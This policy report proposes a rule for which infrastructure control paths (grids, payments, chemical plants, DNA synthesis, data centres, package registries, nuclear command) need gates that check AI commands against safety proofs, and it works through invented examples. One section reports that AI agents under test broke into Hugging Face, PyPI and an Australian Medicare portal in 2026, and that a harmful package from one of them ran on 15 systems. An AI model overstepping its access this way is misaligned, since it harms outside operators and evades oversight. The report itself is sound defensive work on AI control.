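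A list based on the damage equipment could do should stay accurate longer than one based on attackers' abilities. If regulators had rated each valve in 2024 by how hard it was to hack, many of the ratings could be wrong by now. Ratings based on how much gas each valve could release would change only if someone altered the plant.

Owners sometimes make important changes to their plants between reviews. For example, if an owner connects a hand-operated valve to a network, someone may be able to cause harm by operating it remotely. Regulators could require owners to report such changes before making them, rather than at the next review.

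The other exception is that a physical threshold can contain a hidden assumption about the attacker. If a grid can cope with losing anything less than 3,000 MW of generation, and an attacker can shut down only two power stations at once, regulators need to cover stations of 1,500 MW or more. If AI lets the same attacker shut down twelve, the threshold has to fall to 250 MW, even though the stations and the grid haven't changed. Regulators could leave the 3,000 MW figure alone for years, but they would need to check much more often how many stations an attacker could shut down at once.

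## Whether the lists would include systems that could cause a catastrophe

A government that used an existing infrastructure list to decide which systems should require safety proofs would want the list to include the equipment that could do the most harm on command. One can test the existing lists by setting a minimum level of harm, choosing some systems that could exceed it, and checking whether each is listed. California and New York have already written a suitable minimum into their AI laws.

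### A threshold from AI law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates companies that train the most advanced AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition.

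According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version of New York's law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 set the minimum at 100 people killed or seriously injured. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copied California's definition. It helps companies when two states use the same number, but the threshold of 50 is a legislative choice, not a measured boundary between accidents and catastrophes.

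Both laws count the harm only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. These conditions describe a model's behaviour, but a list for gates covers equipment, so its test can keep the laws' numerical thresholds and drop the conditions. A system meets the test if a hostile or mistaken command to it could plausibly kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

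This test covers epidemics better than CISA's priority list does, because it does not require the deaths to be prompt. It is less clear about attacks on many sites. If an AI did $50 million of damage to each of thirty factories over a month, the total would be $1.5 billion, but a court might count thirty separate incidents, and the definitions in both laws do not cover the word "incident". The test also covers financial harm unevenly. Both laws count intangible property, so a theft of $2 billion through a payment system would qualify. A payment failure that reduced the value of shares by $200 billion might not, because New York's law excludes any fall in the value of equity.

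The threshold of 50 deaths is also extremely low compared with the disasters that worry some AI researchers. The world's population, about eight billion, is 160 million times as large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, says that some of them consider human extinction a plausible result of losing control of AI, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. A command that could kill 60 people and one that could kill most of humanity both pass the test, so it matters how many more than 50 people each system could kill.

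### Why these eight systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three features of an AI's surroundings that affect how severe a loss of control could be. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, such as energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms. Access means the channels through which the AI can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the actions it may take, such as running code or making a payment.

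Infrastructure lists are based mainly on criticality. An AI that reads a grid's sensors to forecast demand works in a critical environment, but it can't do much damage if it has no permission to open a breaker. A gate limits what an AI can do with its permissions, so a list of systems that need gates has to be based on information about those permissions, which most infrastructure lists don't include.

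A grid control centre and a payment system that moves very large sums between banks are obvious examples of critical environments. An AI training data centre belongs with the cloud platforms, since an AI with access to that much computing power might be able to run copies of itself. A harmful package in a public registry, a website from which programmers download ready-made code, can reach many organisations at once. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, and a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion.

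A single toxic release from a chemical plant could exceed the threshold. Nuclear command and control, the system through which leaders order the use of nuclear weapons, is on the list because Tegmark and Omohundro give nuclear weapons the highest priority.

The other two systems are a company that makes DNA to order and a biology laboratory that customers operate over the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI agents can now operate laboratory equipment and specialised biological software. It cites a study in which one AI model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. The evidence on whether these abilities make attacks more likely is mixed. One recent trial found that AI gave substantial help with tasks that resemble acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials, which often used small samples and older models, found little or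 no effect.

Some experts reply that an attacker would still have to obtain equipment and restricted materials and carry out difficult procedures. If they are right, that is a good reason to protect the equipment. Controls on the design software are already weak. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards. In another study, 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools were judged to have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those, or about 14 per cent of the top tools, were fully open source. No company can withdraw these open-source tools from people who have already downloaded them, but a DNA supplier can still refuse an order.

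*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a risk assessment from November 2026, also counts critical systems among the risks already more pronounced in practice. It cites an international expert consensus that AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

### What the lists cover

The table shows whether each system falls within one of the sixteen American sectors, whether any American or European rule applies to its owner or site, and whether any rule specifically mentions the control path, meaning the computers and channels that carry commands to the equipment.

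| System | American sector | Rule for the owner or site | Rule that names the control path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid control centre | Energy | Yes: NIS2 and CIP-002 | Yes: CIP-002 |
| Large-value payment system | Financial services | Yes: FSOC can designate the operator | Partly: the law covers the system but not each command |
| Chemical plant with toxic stores | Chemical | Partly: NIS2 if the owner is big enough; CFATS has lapsed | No, though an accident rule covers tanks and pipework |
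| DNA synthesis service | Doubtful | Doubtful | Partly: screening of orders, outside the infrastructure lists |
| Remotely operated biology laboratory | Doubtful | Doubtful, unless it holds a listed organism or toxin | No |
| AI training data centre | Information technology, probably | Depends on who uses it | No |
| Public package registry | Information technology, probably | Doubtful | No |
| Nuclear command and control | Partly: buildings and contractors | No infrastructure rule | Yes, but in a separate law on military computers |

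The grid control centre is the only one of the eight with a clear yes in every column. CIP-002 covers it by rating the cyber systems inside it, so an engineer would know roughly where to put the gates.

#### Payments and chemicals

FEMA's *Critical Infrastructure Sector Descriptions* includes payment systems under "Banking and Finance", the sector's older name. FSOC can designate individual payment utilities, such as the operator of CHIPS.

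In Europe, someone who relied on NIS2 alone could miss T2, the main system for large payments in euros, although its importance is well known. Under financial market infrastructure, NIS2 names trading venues and central counterparties (clearing houses) but not payment systems. Central banks run T2, and NIS2 excludes them from its definition of public administration. The European Central Bank already oversees T2 under a separate regulation for systemically important payment systems.

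The chemical plant shows how much can depend on which law is in force. Before July 2023, CFATS would have required it to declare its stocks of toxic chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program, which aims to prevent accidents, still applies to plants that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. It covers each "process", such as a tank with its connected pipes, so it narrows an engineer's search for the dangerous valve more than a list of sites would. The program was not written to control digital commands, but a regulator could use its filings to find plants worth examining.

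#### DNA synthesis and remote laboratories

CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* does not list biotechnology as a sector, and NSM-22 did not add the bioeconomy sector that CISA's *Section 9002(b) Report* had raised as an option. An official might place a DNA supplier in the chemical sector because of its product, or in health care because of its customers. A laboratory whose robots run experiments for a start-up is harder to place than one that tests samples for hospitals, which clearly belongs to health care.

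Two bills from September 2026 show that Congress has not settled the matter. The first, the National Law Review reports, would give the Department of Homeland Security 45 days to develop and carry out a work plan for protecting biotechnology as critical infrastructure "without adding a new sector". Officials would tell biotechnology companies about their protection under existing sectors, "if applicable", and later check whether any critical areas remained unprotected. The sponsors evidently think existing sectors cover some of the industry but expect to find gaps.

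The second bill would treat systems that hold genetic data as critical infrastructure, which could help protect people's genomes from theft. A DNA supplier's customer database might qualify, but it is less clear that the synthesiser would, because it makes DNA rather than storing information about it.

Under NIS2, a big enough DNA supplier might fall under the chemicals sector, and the remote laboratory could fall under the research sector. NIS2 defines a research organisation as one whose main goal is applied research or experimental development with a view to commercial use of the results, and it excludes educational institutions. A laboratory that carries out other people's experiments might argue that its goal is to sell a service and that any commercial use of the results is up to its customers. A university laboratory would not be covered unless its government chose to include it.

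Specialised biosecurity rules fill some of these gaps. The US Select Agent Program lists viruses, bacteria and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or plants. Unless an exemption applies, an organisation must register before it can possess, use or transfer one of them. It then faces inspections, and its staff undergo security checks. The rules also cover some genetic material that could be used to make a listed virus. They have no exemption for small size or low turnover, so they can apply to a 15-person company.

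But the Program lists biological material, so it covers a laboratory only when that material is involved. A remote laboratory that holds nothing on the list may have equipment capable of dangerous work without having to register. A list of named organisms can also miss new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a biological AI model that generated a significantly modified virus from scratch. The experiment shows why a regulator can't rely on names alone, although it doesn't show that AI can design a human pandemic, because the virus infects only bacteria.

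Synthesis screening comes closer to a gate than anything on the infrastructure lists, because the supplier checks each order before making it. It compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences from known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. This doesn't prove that the order is safe, since a harmful sequence may not closely resemble anything in the database. But the supplier can already stop an order at this step, so a gate could go there.

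American screening rules have depended on who pays for the research. A 2024 White House framework required recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, an executive order directed officials to revise or replace the framework. A condition on federal funding does not directly bind customers who buy DNA with private money.

#### AI data centres and package registries

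Whether NIS2 covers an AI training data centre depends on who runs the centre and for whom. The directive includes companies that provide data-centre services, but its preamble says the term should not apply to data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. If an AI company rents space from a data-centre operator, the operator can be an essential entity. If the AI company owns the building and trains only its own models there, the same chips could fall outside the data-centre heading, even though a gate that controls access to them would be just as useful.

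The California and New York laws cover developers and do not list data centres. They apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Two companies could each use 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the same building and both stay below the compute threshold, even though the building supplied 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total.

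New York's original law also counted models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Cooley reports that the amended law dropped this provision. A distilled model can therefore fall below the threshold even if it has learned much of what makes the larger one dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, a state agency must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

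The package registry fits the American information technology sector better than it fits NIS2. The registries NIS2 names are for internet domain names. A non-profit organisation that distributes free code might count as a cloud provider on a generous reading, but it would then have to meet the size rule. The four tests for small organisations could still bring it in, because disruption of a popular registry might create a systemic risk. However, a registry is most dangerous when it runs without disruption and delivers a harmful package to everyone who requests it.

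#### Nuclear command and control

The American "Nuclear Reactors, Materials, and Waste" sector covers civilian facilities. The government facilities sector can include military buildings, and the defence industrial base can include companies that build weapons systems, but neither heading specifically mentions the channel that carries a launch order. The EU's NIS2 directive excludes defence bodies.

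A separate American law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, does cover the control path. It gives special treatment to national security systems, which include computers used for "command and control of military forces" and those integral to a weapon. The definition depends on what a computer controls, as a rule for gates would. Nuclear command and control is missing from the infrastructure lists mainly because military authorities already protect it under their own rules. Those rules are largely secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether they would require anything like a safety proof.

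The AI laws in California and New York also exclude risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. That exclusion would not cover an order forged by an intruder, but it might cover a mistaken recommendation from an AI that the government had lawfully deployed.

#### Coverage and the scale of harm

The infrastructure lists are weakest on the systems that could kill the most people. A pathogen could spread around the world, a nuclear war could kill a large part of the world's population, and the arguments about extinction from AI concern the kind of model that companies train in large data centres. The table's doubtful and partial entries are for these systems. The systems that the lists cover best could still do great harm. A hostile command to a control centre or payment system could do enormous damage to a country, and a toxic release could kill thousands of people near a plant,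 but it is hard to see how any of these systems could threaten humanity as a whole.

Eight examples cannot establish a general rule, and different examples would change the pattern somewhat. Large dams, for instance, can kill many people and have their own sector. But the pattern has a plausible explanation. Officials built the infrastructure lists around services that the public uses every day, and these do not include handling pathogens or launching missiles.

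### The systems that AI agents reached in 2026

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI carrying out a complete real-world cyberattack. That statement was out of date within six months. AI agents got into several outside systems during 2026, and three of those systems are useful for testing the lists.

The first was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into it. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The second was PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a harmful package from one of its models had run on 15 systems. The third was an online portal for Medicare,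 Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| System reached | American lists | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably within the information technology sector; no public record of an individual listing | Possibly, as a cloud provider |
| PyPI | Probably within the information technology sector; no public record of an individual listing | Doubtful |
| Australian Medicare portal | No, because it is a foreign government's system | No, for the same reason |

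Nobody outside the American government can be certain who or what is listed, because the priority list is classified and officials do not publish the names of section 9 companies. Hugging Face could count as a cloud provider under NIS2 because it also rents out computing power for running models. That would depend on how the authorities classified that part of its business and whether the company was big enough.

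An American equivalent of the Medicare portal would fall within the government facilities sector and could be a High Value Asset. But a country's list has no force abroad, and an AI running in one country can send commands to equipment in another. A state that placed gates on all its own DNA synthesisers would still be exposed to a virus made abroad.

None of these incidents is known to have come close to 50 serious casualties or $1 billion of damage, so they are evidence about what agents can reach but little evidence about what could cause a catastrophe. They are also a biased sample. The agents at Hugging Face and PyPI were being tested on their computer skills, which probably drew them towards services that programmers use. A person planning a massacre would direct an agent at other targets. The absence of power stations and chemical plants from these three incidents is therefore weak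 evidence that such places are safe.

Even so, two of the three are shared digital services that a planner looking for essential supplies could easily overlook. Many programmers would lose a day's work if PyPI closed for a day, but if it distributed a harmful package for that long, the damage could spread to thousands of organisations, including some that are on the lists. For example, a utility might have a gate on every breaker and still install the package on the computer that writes its safety rules.

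### Dangerous systems left out and harmless ones included

All eight systems in the comparison are dangerous, so it can show which dangerous systems the lists leave out but not how much harmless equipment they include.

The commercial facilities sector includes stadiums, shopping centres, hotels and casinos. These belong on a list of places to protect from bombs because they hold large crowds, but few of the devices in a stadium could seriously injure 50 people on command. The scoreboard, ticket machines and turnstiles could inconvenience many people. An ice rink that uses ammonia for cooling is more dangerous, since a large release could be deadly. Requiring safety proofs by sector would mean either requiring them for the scoreboard too or examining each device anyway.

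This example uses invented numbers to show how the two errors trade off. A country has 10 million actuators, of which 10,000 could exceed the threshold. Each gate costs $300,000. The country can choose between a broad list based on sectors and a narrow one based on particular kinds of equipment.

| | Broad list | Narrow list |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators listed | 9.5 million | 20,000 |
| Dangerous ones included | 9,900 | 6,000 |
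| Dangerous ones left out | 100 | 4,000 |
| Harmless ones included | 9,490,100 | 14,000 |
| Cost of gates | $2.85 trillion | $6 billion |

The broad list leaves out far fewer dangerous machines, but it costs 475 times as much as the narrow list, and nearly all of the money goes on equipment that could never have caused a catastrophe. The narrow list is affordable but leaves out 4,000 dangerous machines, or 40 per cent of them. Neither list is good enough, but the country would do better to choose the narrow one and spend some of the $2.844 trillion it saves on finding the machines left out.

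Missing a machine matters more the further its worst possible harm exceeds the threshold. Suppose each missed machine has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of causing that harm. If the harm is $1 billion, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. A $300,000 gate that lasts twenty years costs $15,000 a year, so it would not be worth fitting on those grounds. If the harm is $1 trillion, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and the gate is well worth its cost. The 1 in 100,000 figure is a guess, and nobody has good data for events this rare. Regulators can therefore tolerate some omissions among machines that barely meet the threshold, but very few among those that could start a pandemic.

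Listing harmless equipment means buying more gates, each of which can block a legitimate command, and it also takes up inspectors' time. If 50 inspectors could each examine 200 devices a year, they would need two years for the narrow list and 950 for the broad one.

### Whether the broad sectors already cover everything

Defenders of the present system can reply that the sixteen sectors are broad enough to include every system in the table. DNA suppliers can go under chemicals or health care, registries under information technology, and military contractors under the defence industrial base. The sectors cover both physical and virtual systems, so they exclude hardly any kind of equipment. Adding a sector also means adding officials, councils and plans. The sponsors of the 2026 biotechnology bill seem to have accepted this argument, since they want to protect the industry without creating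 a new sector.

The reply works quite well for what sectors are meant to do. If a DNA supplier discovers an intruder in its computers, it needs an agency to call and a way to hear about similar attacks. A sector can provide both even if its name doesn't quite fit the company. A broad heading also lets officials include a new industry without waiting years for a president to revise the list.

The broad list doesn't help decide where gates should go. In the invented country, one in every 1,000 of the 10 million actuators is dangerous, compared with one in 960 of the 9.5 million on the broad list. An engineer who learns that a valve is in a listed sector therefore learns almost nothing about whether it needs a gate. On the narrow list, three in every ten actuators are dangerous, so a listing is a good reason to examine the machine closely.

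Listing whole sectors would include far too many systems. The statutory test covers only systems whose loss would be debilitating for the country, which is rarely true of any one machine, so a strict application would exclude the small DNA supplier as well as the scoreboard. The Congressional Research Service notes that systems outside the definition can still pose systemic risk when someone attacks them, because they connect to others.

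## How to turn designation criteria into a rule for requiring proofs

The European Union's AI Act and a 2025 Montana law already set requirements for AI that runs critical infrastructure, and cybersecurity agencies in seven countries have published joint guidance on it. None of these requires a proof that a command is safe, but some of their definitions are useful for deciding where gates should go.

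### The EU's entry for safety components

The AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" AI systems, and Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 2 covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight among the duties of companies that supply or use these systems.

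Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the start to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). The delay was partly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026, they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A law on gates would also need standards, such as one for the format of proofs, and could be delayed in the same way.

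McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the Act will not apply to a high-risk system already in use by December 2027 unless its design changes significantly or a public authority uses it. A public authority using such a system has until August 2030 to comply. A similar exemption would badly weaken a law on gates, because power stations and chemical plants keep their equipment for decades.

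The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) interpret the infrastructure entry narrowly. Under the draft, the AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and a government must have identified its operator as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. An AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre could qualify. An AI used only to improve efficiency, lower costs or provide cybersecurity would not. The guidelines are not binding, and the final version is due before the duties start.

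This interpretation covers AI that people rely on for protection, but it can leave out AI that could do damage by sending a command. For example, an AI that opens and closes valves at a gas terminal to save energy could burst a pipe with a bad command, yet it might be left out because its purpose is to cut costs. In an example from the European Commission, an AI forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability, but does not treat the system as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. This is a reasonable way to spare companies paperwork for forecasting software, but a rule for gates would have to start from what the equipment can do, whatever the AI's purpose.

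### Montana's law and the joint guidance

Montana's *Right to Compute Act*, signed in April 2025, mainly protects private computing from the state, allowing only restrictions that are "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. But if a critical AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, the act requires whoever uses the AI to write a reasonable risk management policy. They can write it after they start using the system, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. An AI system is critical if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define.

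According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the original bill required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. An off switch would have limited the damage from a series of bad commands, although it could not have stopped the first one.

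The Act could also restrict any Montana state agency that wanted to require gates, since a gate limits how an owner may use a computer. The agency could more easily defend a short list of equipment that could cause a disaster than a rule for every device in a sector.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the joint guidance from the seven countries, covers AI used in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical processes. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, set safe operating bounds, and be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. It states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The safe operating bounds resemble the rule that a gate would enforce,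 but the guidance is voluntary.

### A selection rule

The rule that follows is this report's own synthesis, and no government has adopted it. It applies to control paths, meaning the computers and channels that carry commands to equipment:

*A control path needs a gate if hostile or mistaken commands sent through it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, before people would notice and stop them.*

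The table shows where each part of the rule and its procedure comes from, and how it would have to change.

| Part | Source | Change for gates |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse-harm threshold | California's and New York's AI laws, and the word "misused" in the grid rules | Drop the conditions about how an AI model behaves |
| Time window | The 15-minute test in the grid rules | Measure up to the last moment when people could prevent the harm |
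| Narrowest control path | Designation of clearing houses and payment systems | Apply it to any channel that carries commands to equipment |
| Addition across similar units | Clusters on the US priority list | Include long attacks and shared software as well as single events |
| Check for substitutes | The Basel Committee's score for banks | Consider the attacker's alternatives instead of the customers' |
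| Named decision-maker | The CFATS programme for chemical plants | Have owners report control paths as well as quantities |
| Right of appeal | The Dodd-Frank Act | Let neighbours appeal when the agency leaves equipment out |
| Trigger for review | The duty to rate new equipment under the grid rules, and the two-year reviews in NIS2 | Add a review when attackers become able to reach more sites |

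#### Harm and time

An agency would estimate deaths and losses once for each type of equipment, then convert the result into a quantity an engineer can measure, such as megawatts or tonnes of gas an hour. Owners would not have to guess how many people might die, the task that made nominations so difficult for American states.

The estimate should count a safeguard only if an attacker could not disable it with a command. A mechanical relief valve should count, because it opens under pressure whatever the computers do. A backup controller on the same network might fail in the same attack. The European Commission also considers backup systems when it decides whether an AI is a safety component.

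The time window has to suit slow harms as well as fast ones. A turbine can wreck itself in seconds, but a virus made from synthetic DNA might take months to spread. Staff at a DNA supplier that takes three days to make an order have plenty of time to cancel it, but they won't if the order looks normal. The window closes when the order ships, and the test is whether anyone would probably have noticed the danger by then.

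A person who approves hundreds of commands an hour is unlikely to notice a single bad one, so having a person in the loop should not exempt a system from the rule. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement similarly does not remove an AI system's high-risk status.

#### Where the commands come from

To find the narrowest control path, engineers would start at a dangerous actuator and trace every route a command can take to reach it. Thirty valves might all take commands from one control-room computer, so one gate there could cover them. But if each valve also has a maintenance port, someone with a laptop could bypass the gate. The owner would then have to lock the ports or fit gates at the valves.

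Engineers would then add up the harm from everything that the same login, update or software flaw could reach, no matter who owns it. The same Mondaq article describes a related principle in the European Commission's draft, that authorities should assess the parts of a divided AI system together so that suppliers cannot avoid the rules by splitting it up. If machines share a controller flaw but have no common channel, a single gate could not protect them, so the agency would have to list that controller model wherever it is used.

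The check for substitutes prevents an attacker from simply switching to another machine when one is gated. If an attacker could get the same result from other machines of the same type, the agency would list the whole type. Even so, no list can cover equipment built in secret.

#### Decisions, appeals and reviews

Owners would report what their equipment can do and what it is connected to, and one named agency would decide which equipment to list as requiring a safety proof. Owners could appeal a listing to an independent tribunal, and people living nearby could appeal if equipment was left off the list.

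The agency would review a listing when an owner increased a machine's capacity or connected it to a network. It would also review the thresholds every two years, or sooner if tests showed that attackers could take over more sites at once.

The regulator should test the rule on a sample of sites before making it binding. In 2009, the Department of Homeland Security changed the criteria for its priority list so that they depended entirely on consequences. Four years later, the Government Accountability Office found that the department had neither identified the effect of its changes nor validated its approach.

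### A worked case with 200 sites

In this invented case, 200 companies each own a battery site that can supply 20 megawatts (MW) to the grid or draw 20 MW from it. They all use one vendor's online platform, where an AI schedules charging and discharging to maximize the owners' earnings. The grid keeps 3,000 MW in reserve for sudden losses.

If a platform controls 200 sites of 20 MW each, a 1,500 MW threshold applied to each site excludes all of them, even though the platform controls 4,000 MW in total.

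The vendor is not a utility, so the grid standard does not apply to it. The EU's infrastructure entry probably would not cover the AI either, because the AI is there to earn money and governments would have little reason to identify the owner of a 20 MW battery as critical.

One evening, all the batteries are supplying full power when an intruder takes over the platform. If the intruder orders them to stop, the grid loses 4,000 MW of supply. If the intruder orders them to charge at full power, the grid also gains 4,000 MW of demand, so the total change is 8,000 MW. The table is based on three assumptions. Reserves cover the first 3,000 MW, and operators must cut off customers to make up the rest. Each person accounts for one kilowatt of demand. The blackout causes 20 deaths for every million people cut off.

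| Command to all 200 sites | Change | Shortfall after reserves | People cut off | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1 million | 20 |
| Charge at full power | 8,000 MW | 5,000 MW | 5 million | 100 |

An official who considered only an outage of the platform would expect 20 deaths, which is below the threshold of 50. Expected deaths exceed the threshold only if someone misuses the platform.

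It also meets the time condition. The batteries respond within about a second, while the grid's operators would need ten minutes to disconnect the platform.

The narrowest control path is the platform's outgoing channel. A gate there could enforce a rule that commands may not cut the batteries' net supply by more than 2,000 MW in any ten minutes. The AI would attach a proof that its next set of commands, together with those already sent, stays within this limit. An intruder would then need at least half an hour to make the whole 8,000 MW change. If operators disconnected the platform within ten minutes, the loss would be at most 2,000 MW, which the reserves could cover.

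One gate at the platform costs $300,000, while putting one at every site would cost $60 million. The sites would still need a small change so that they accept only commands with the gate's digital signature. The gate would also have to check software updates, because a hostile update could make the batteries stop checking for the signature. A person at one site could change the supply by at most 40 MW.

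#### A threshold that engineers can check

Under the same assumptions, 50 deaths correspond to a shortfall of 2,500 MW. Adding the 3,000 MW of reserves gives a change of 5,500 MW. The agency could therefore list any platform able to change the balance of supply and demand by more than 5,500 MW within ten minutes. This rule would cover a platform with 138 or more of these sites, since 138 sites could change the balance by 5,520 MW and 137 could change it by only 5,480 MW.

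The vendor might respond by splitting the platform into four, each with 50 sites and a maximum change of 2,000 MW. If the four platforms were really separate, an intruder who took over one could not cause a change larger than the grid's reserves, and the vendor would rightly come off the list. If they all took updates from the same server, the agency would count them together, for a total of still 8,000 MW.

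### What different lists would cost

A government could simply require gates for everything on an existing list. The table compares the top level of the 2021 US priority list, the whole of that list, and the organisations that CISA's proposed reporting rule would cover. Its figures are based on ten gates per asset or organisation, a cost of $300,000 per gate, and 50 inspectors who can each examine 200 gates a year.

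| List | Gates | Cost | Time to inspect them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 Level 1 assets | 880 | $264 million | About a month |
| 1,404 priority assets | 14,040 | $4.2 billion | 1.4 years |
| 316,000 organisations | 3.16 million | $948 billion | 316 years |

The number of gates at each site is a guess, and the total cost depends heavily on it. If each of the 88 Level 1 assets were a large plant with 500 dangerous valves and breakers, they would need 44,000 gates in total, at a cost of $13.2 billion. Finding control paths that each cover many actuators could bring the cost back down.

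Requiring proofs for the first two lists would be affordable, but officials chose those assets based on the effects of losing them, and the criteria handle cyberattacks poorly. The third list might include the battery vendor if the company is big enough. But a rule requiring organisations to gate their own actuators would not affect the vendor, because the batteries belong to its customers.

Nobody has counted how many control paths the selection rule would cover. An agency could start by having engineers trace the control paths at the 88 Level 1 assets and at a sample of DNA suppliers and companies that operate equipment remotely. This would cost far less than fitting gates and would show whether the rule would produce hundreds of listings or hundreds of thousands.

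### Gates that block the wrong command

A gate blocks even a safe command if the AI fails to find a proof for it. If the grid needs that command, blocking it could cause an outage.

Hostile commands are so rare that most blocked commands could be legitimate. Suppose the battery platform sends 1,000 commands a day and the gate wrongly blocks one in 100,000. It would block three or four legitimate commands a year. If a hostile command arrives once in twenty years, the gate would block about 73 legitimate commands for each hostile one it stopped. CISA advises operators to make this kind of comparison for AI systems and warns that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents.

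Whether 73 mistakes are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. When the gate blocks a battery command, the sites can keep their previous setting, and the owners may lose some income. Blocking a command that sends cooling water to a reactor could be disastrous. The agency should therefore require a gate only where the equipment has a safe state to fall back on, or where the owner first installs a backup that can bring the equipment to a safe state. Engineers can also prepare proofs for common emergency commands in advance, so operators don't have to wait for the AI to find them.

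Some mistakes come from a badly written rule. If a fault suddenly disconnects several large cities, the grid has too much power and the batteries need to start charging immediately, but the 2,000 MW limit would block the command to charge. A better rule would relax the limit when the grid's frequency is too high, which indicates excess supply. The gate would need to measure the frequency itself, since an intruder could otherwise send it a false reading.

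CISA also advises operators to plan how they would bypass an AI system that fails. A gate needs a bypass too, but an attacker would look for a remote one first. Each battery site could instead have a physical key that works only at that site. To exceed the threshold, an attacker would then need people at 138 sites.

### Whether to publish the list

A public list of gated machines would help attackers find dangerous equipment and reveal which similar machines had no gate. The agency could keep names and locations confidential but still publish its criteria.

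If the 5,500 MW threshold is public, vendors can check whether their platforms meet it and design safer ones. Attackers learn only that very large platforms are dangerous, which is already well known.

The European Commission has tried to solve a similar confidentiality problem with suppliers. An operator whose status as a critical entity is confidential can use its purchase contract to require that an AI system meet the high-risk rules, without explaining why. The Commission notes that other companies may also buy compliant systems, for reasons such as limiting their liability. The operator's status stays hidden only if enough of them do. If only the owners of listed equipment bought gates, the manufacturer's customer records would amount to a copy of the list.

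Confidentiality also makes appeals harder for neighbours, who cannot object to an omission they don't know about. A tribunal could let them ask about a particular plant and examine the agency's evidence in private. The drawback is that they would have to trust the tribunal's answer without seeing the evidence.

### Equipment that nobody can model well

A gate checks only the command, so it doesn't have to predict what a large neural network will do, which critics of formal verification doubt is possible. They also doubt that anyone could define "safe" completely. A gate still needs a definition that includes the harms that matter, because a proof that a tank will stay below its pressure limit doesn't rule out a fire. It also needs an accurate description of the equipment.

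Descriptions also become wrong as equipment wears out. In the gas tank example from the start of the report, if the sensor reads 7.0 bar, the gate would accept a command to open the valve fully for 5.6 seconds, because the highest pressure it calculates is exactly the 10 bar limit. If wear has increased the filling rate from 0.5 to 0.6 bar a second, the pressure could reach 7.0 + 0.2 + (0.6 × 5.6), or 10.56 bar, even though every step of the proof is still valid.

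Engineers can leave a margin for wear. If they assume a rate of 0.75 bar a second, the proof holds until the valve fills the tank 50 per cent faster than it did when new. But the gate would then let the valve stay fully open for only about 3.7 seconds, a third less than before, and would block some safe commands. Regular measurements would let engineers use a smaller margin.

Speed is another limitation. CISA warns that AI systems may be too slow for the strict timing requirements of some operational technology, and a gate adds more delay. A protective switch that must disconnect a damaged power line in a fraction of a second may not have time to wait for a proof. Engineers could instead prove in advance that the switch's fixed program is safe, and use the gate to check any command that would change that program.

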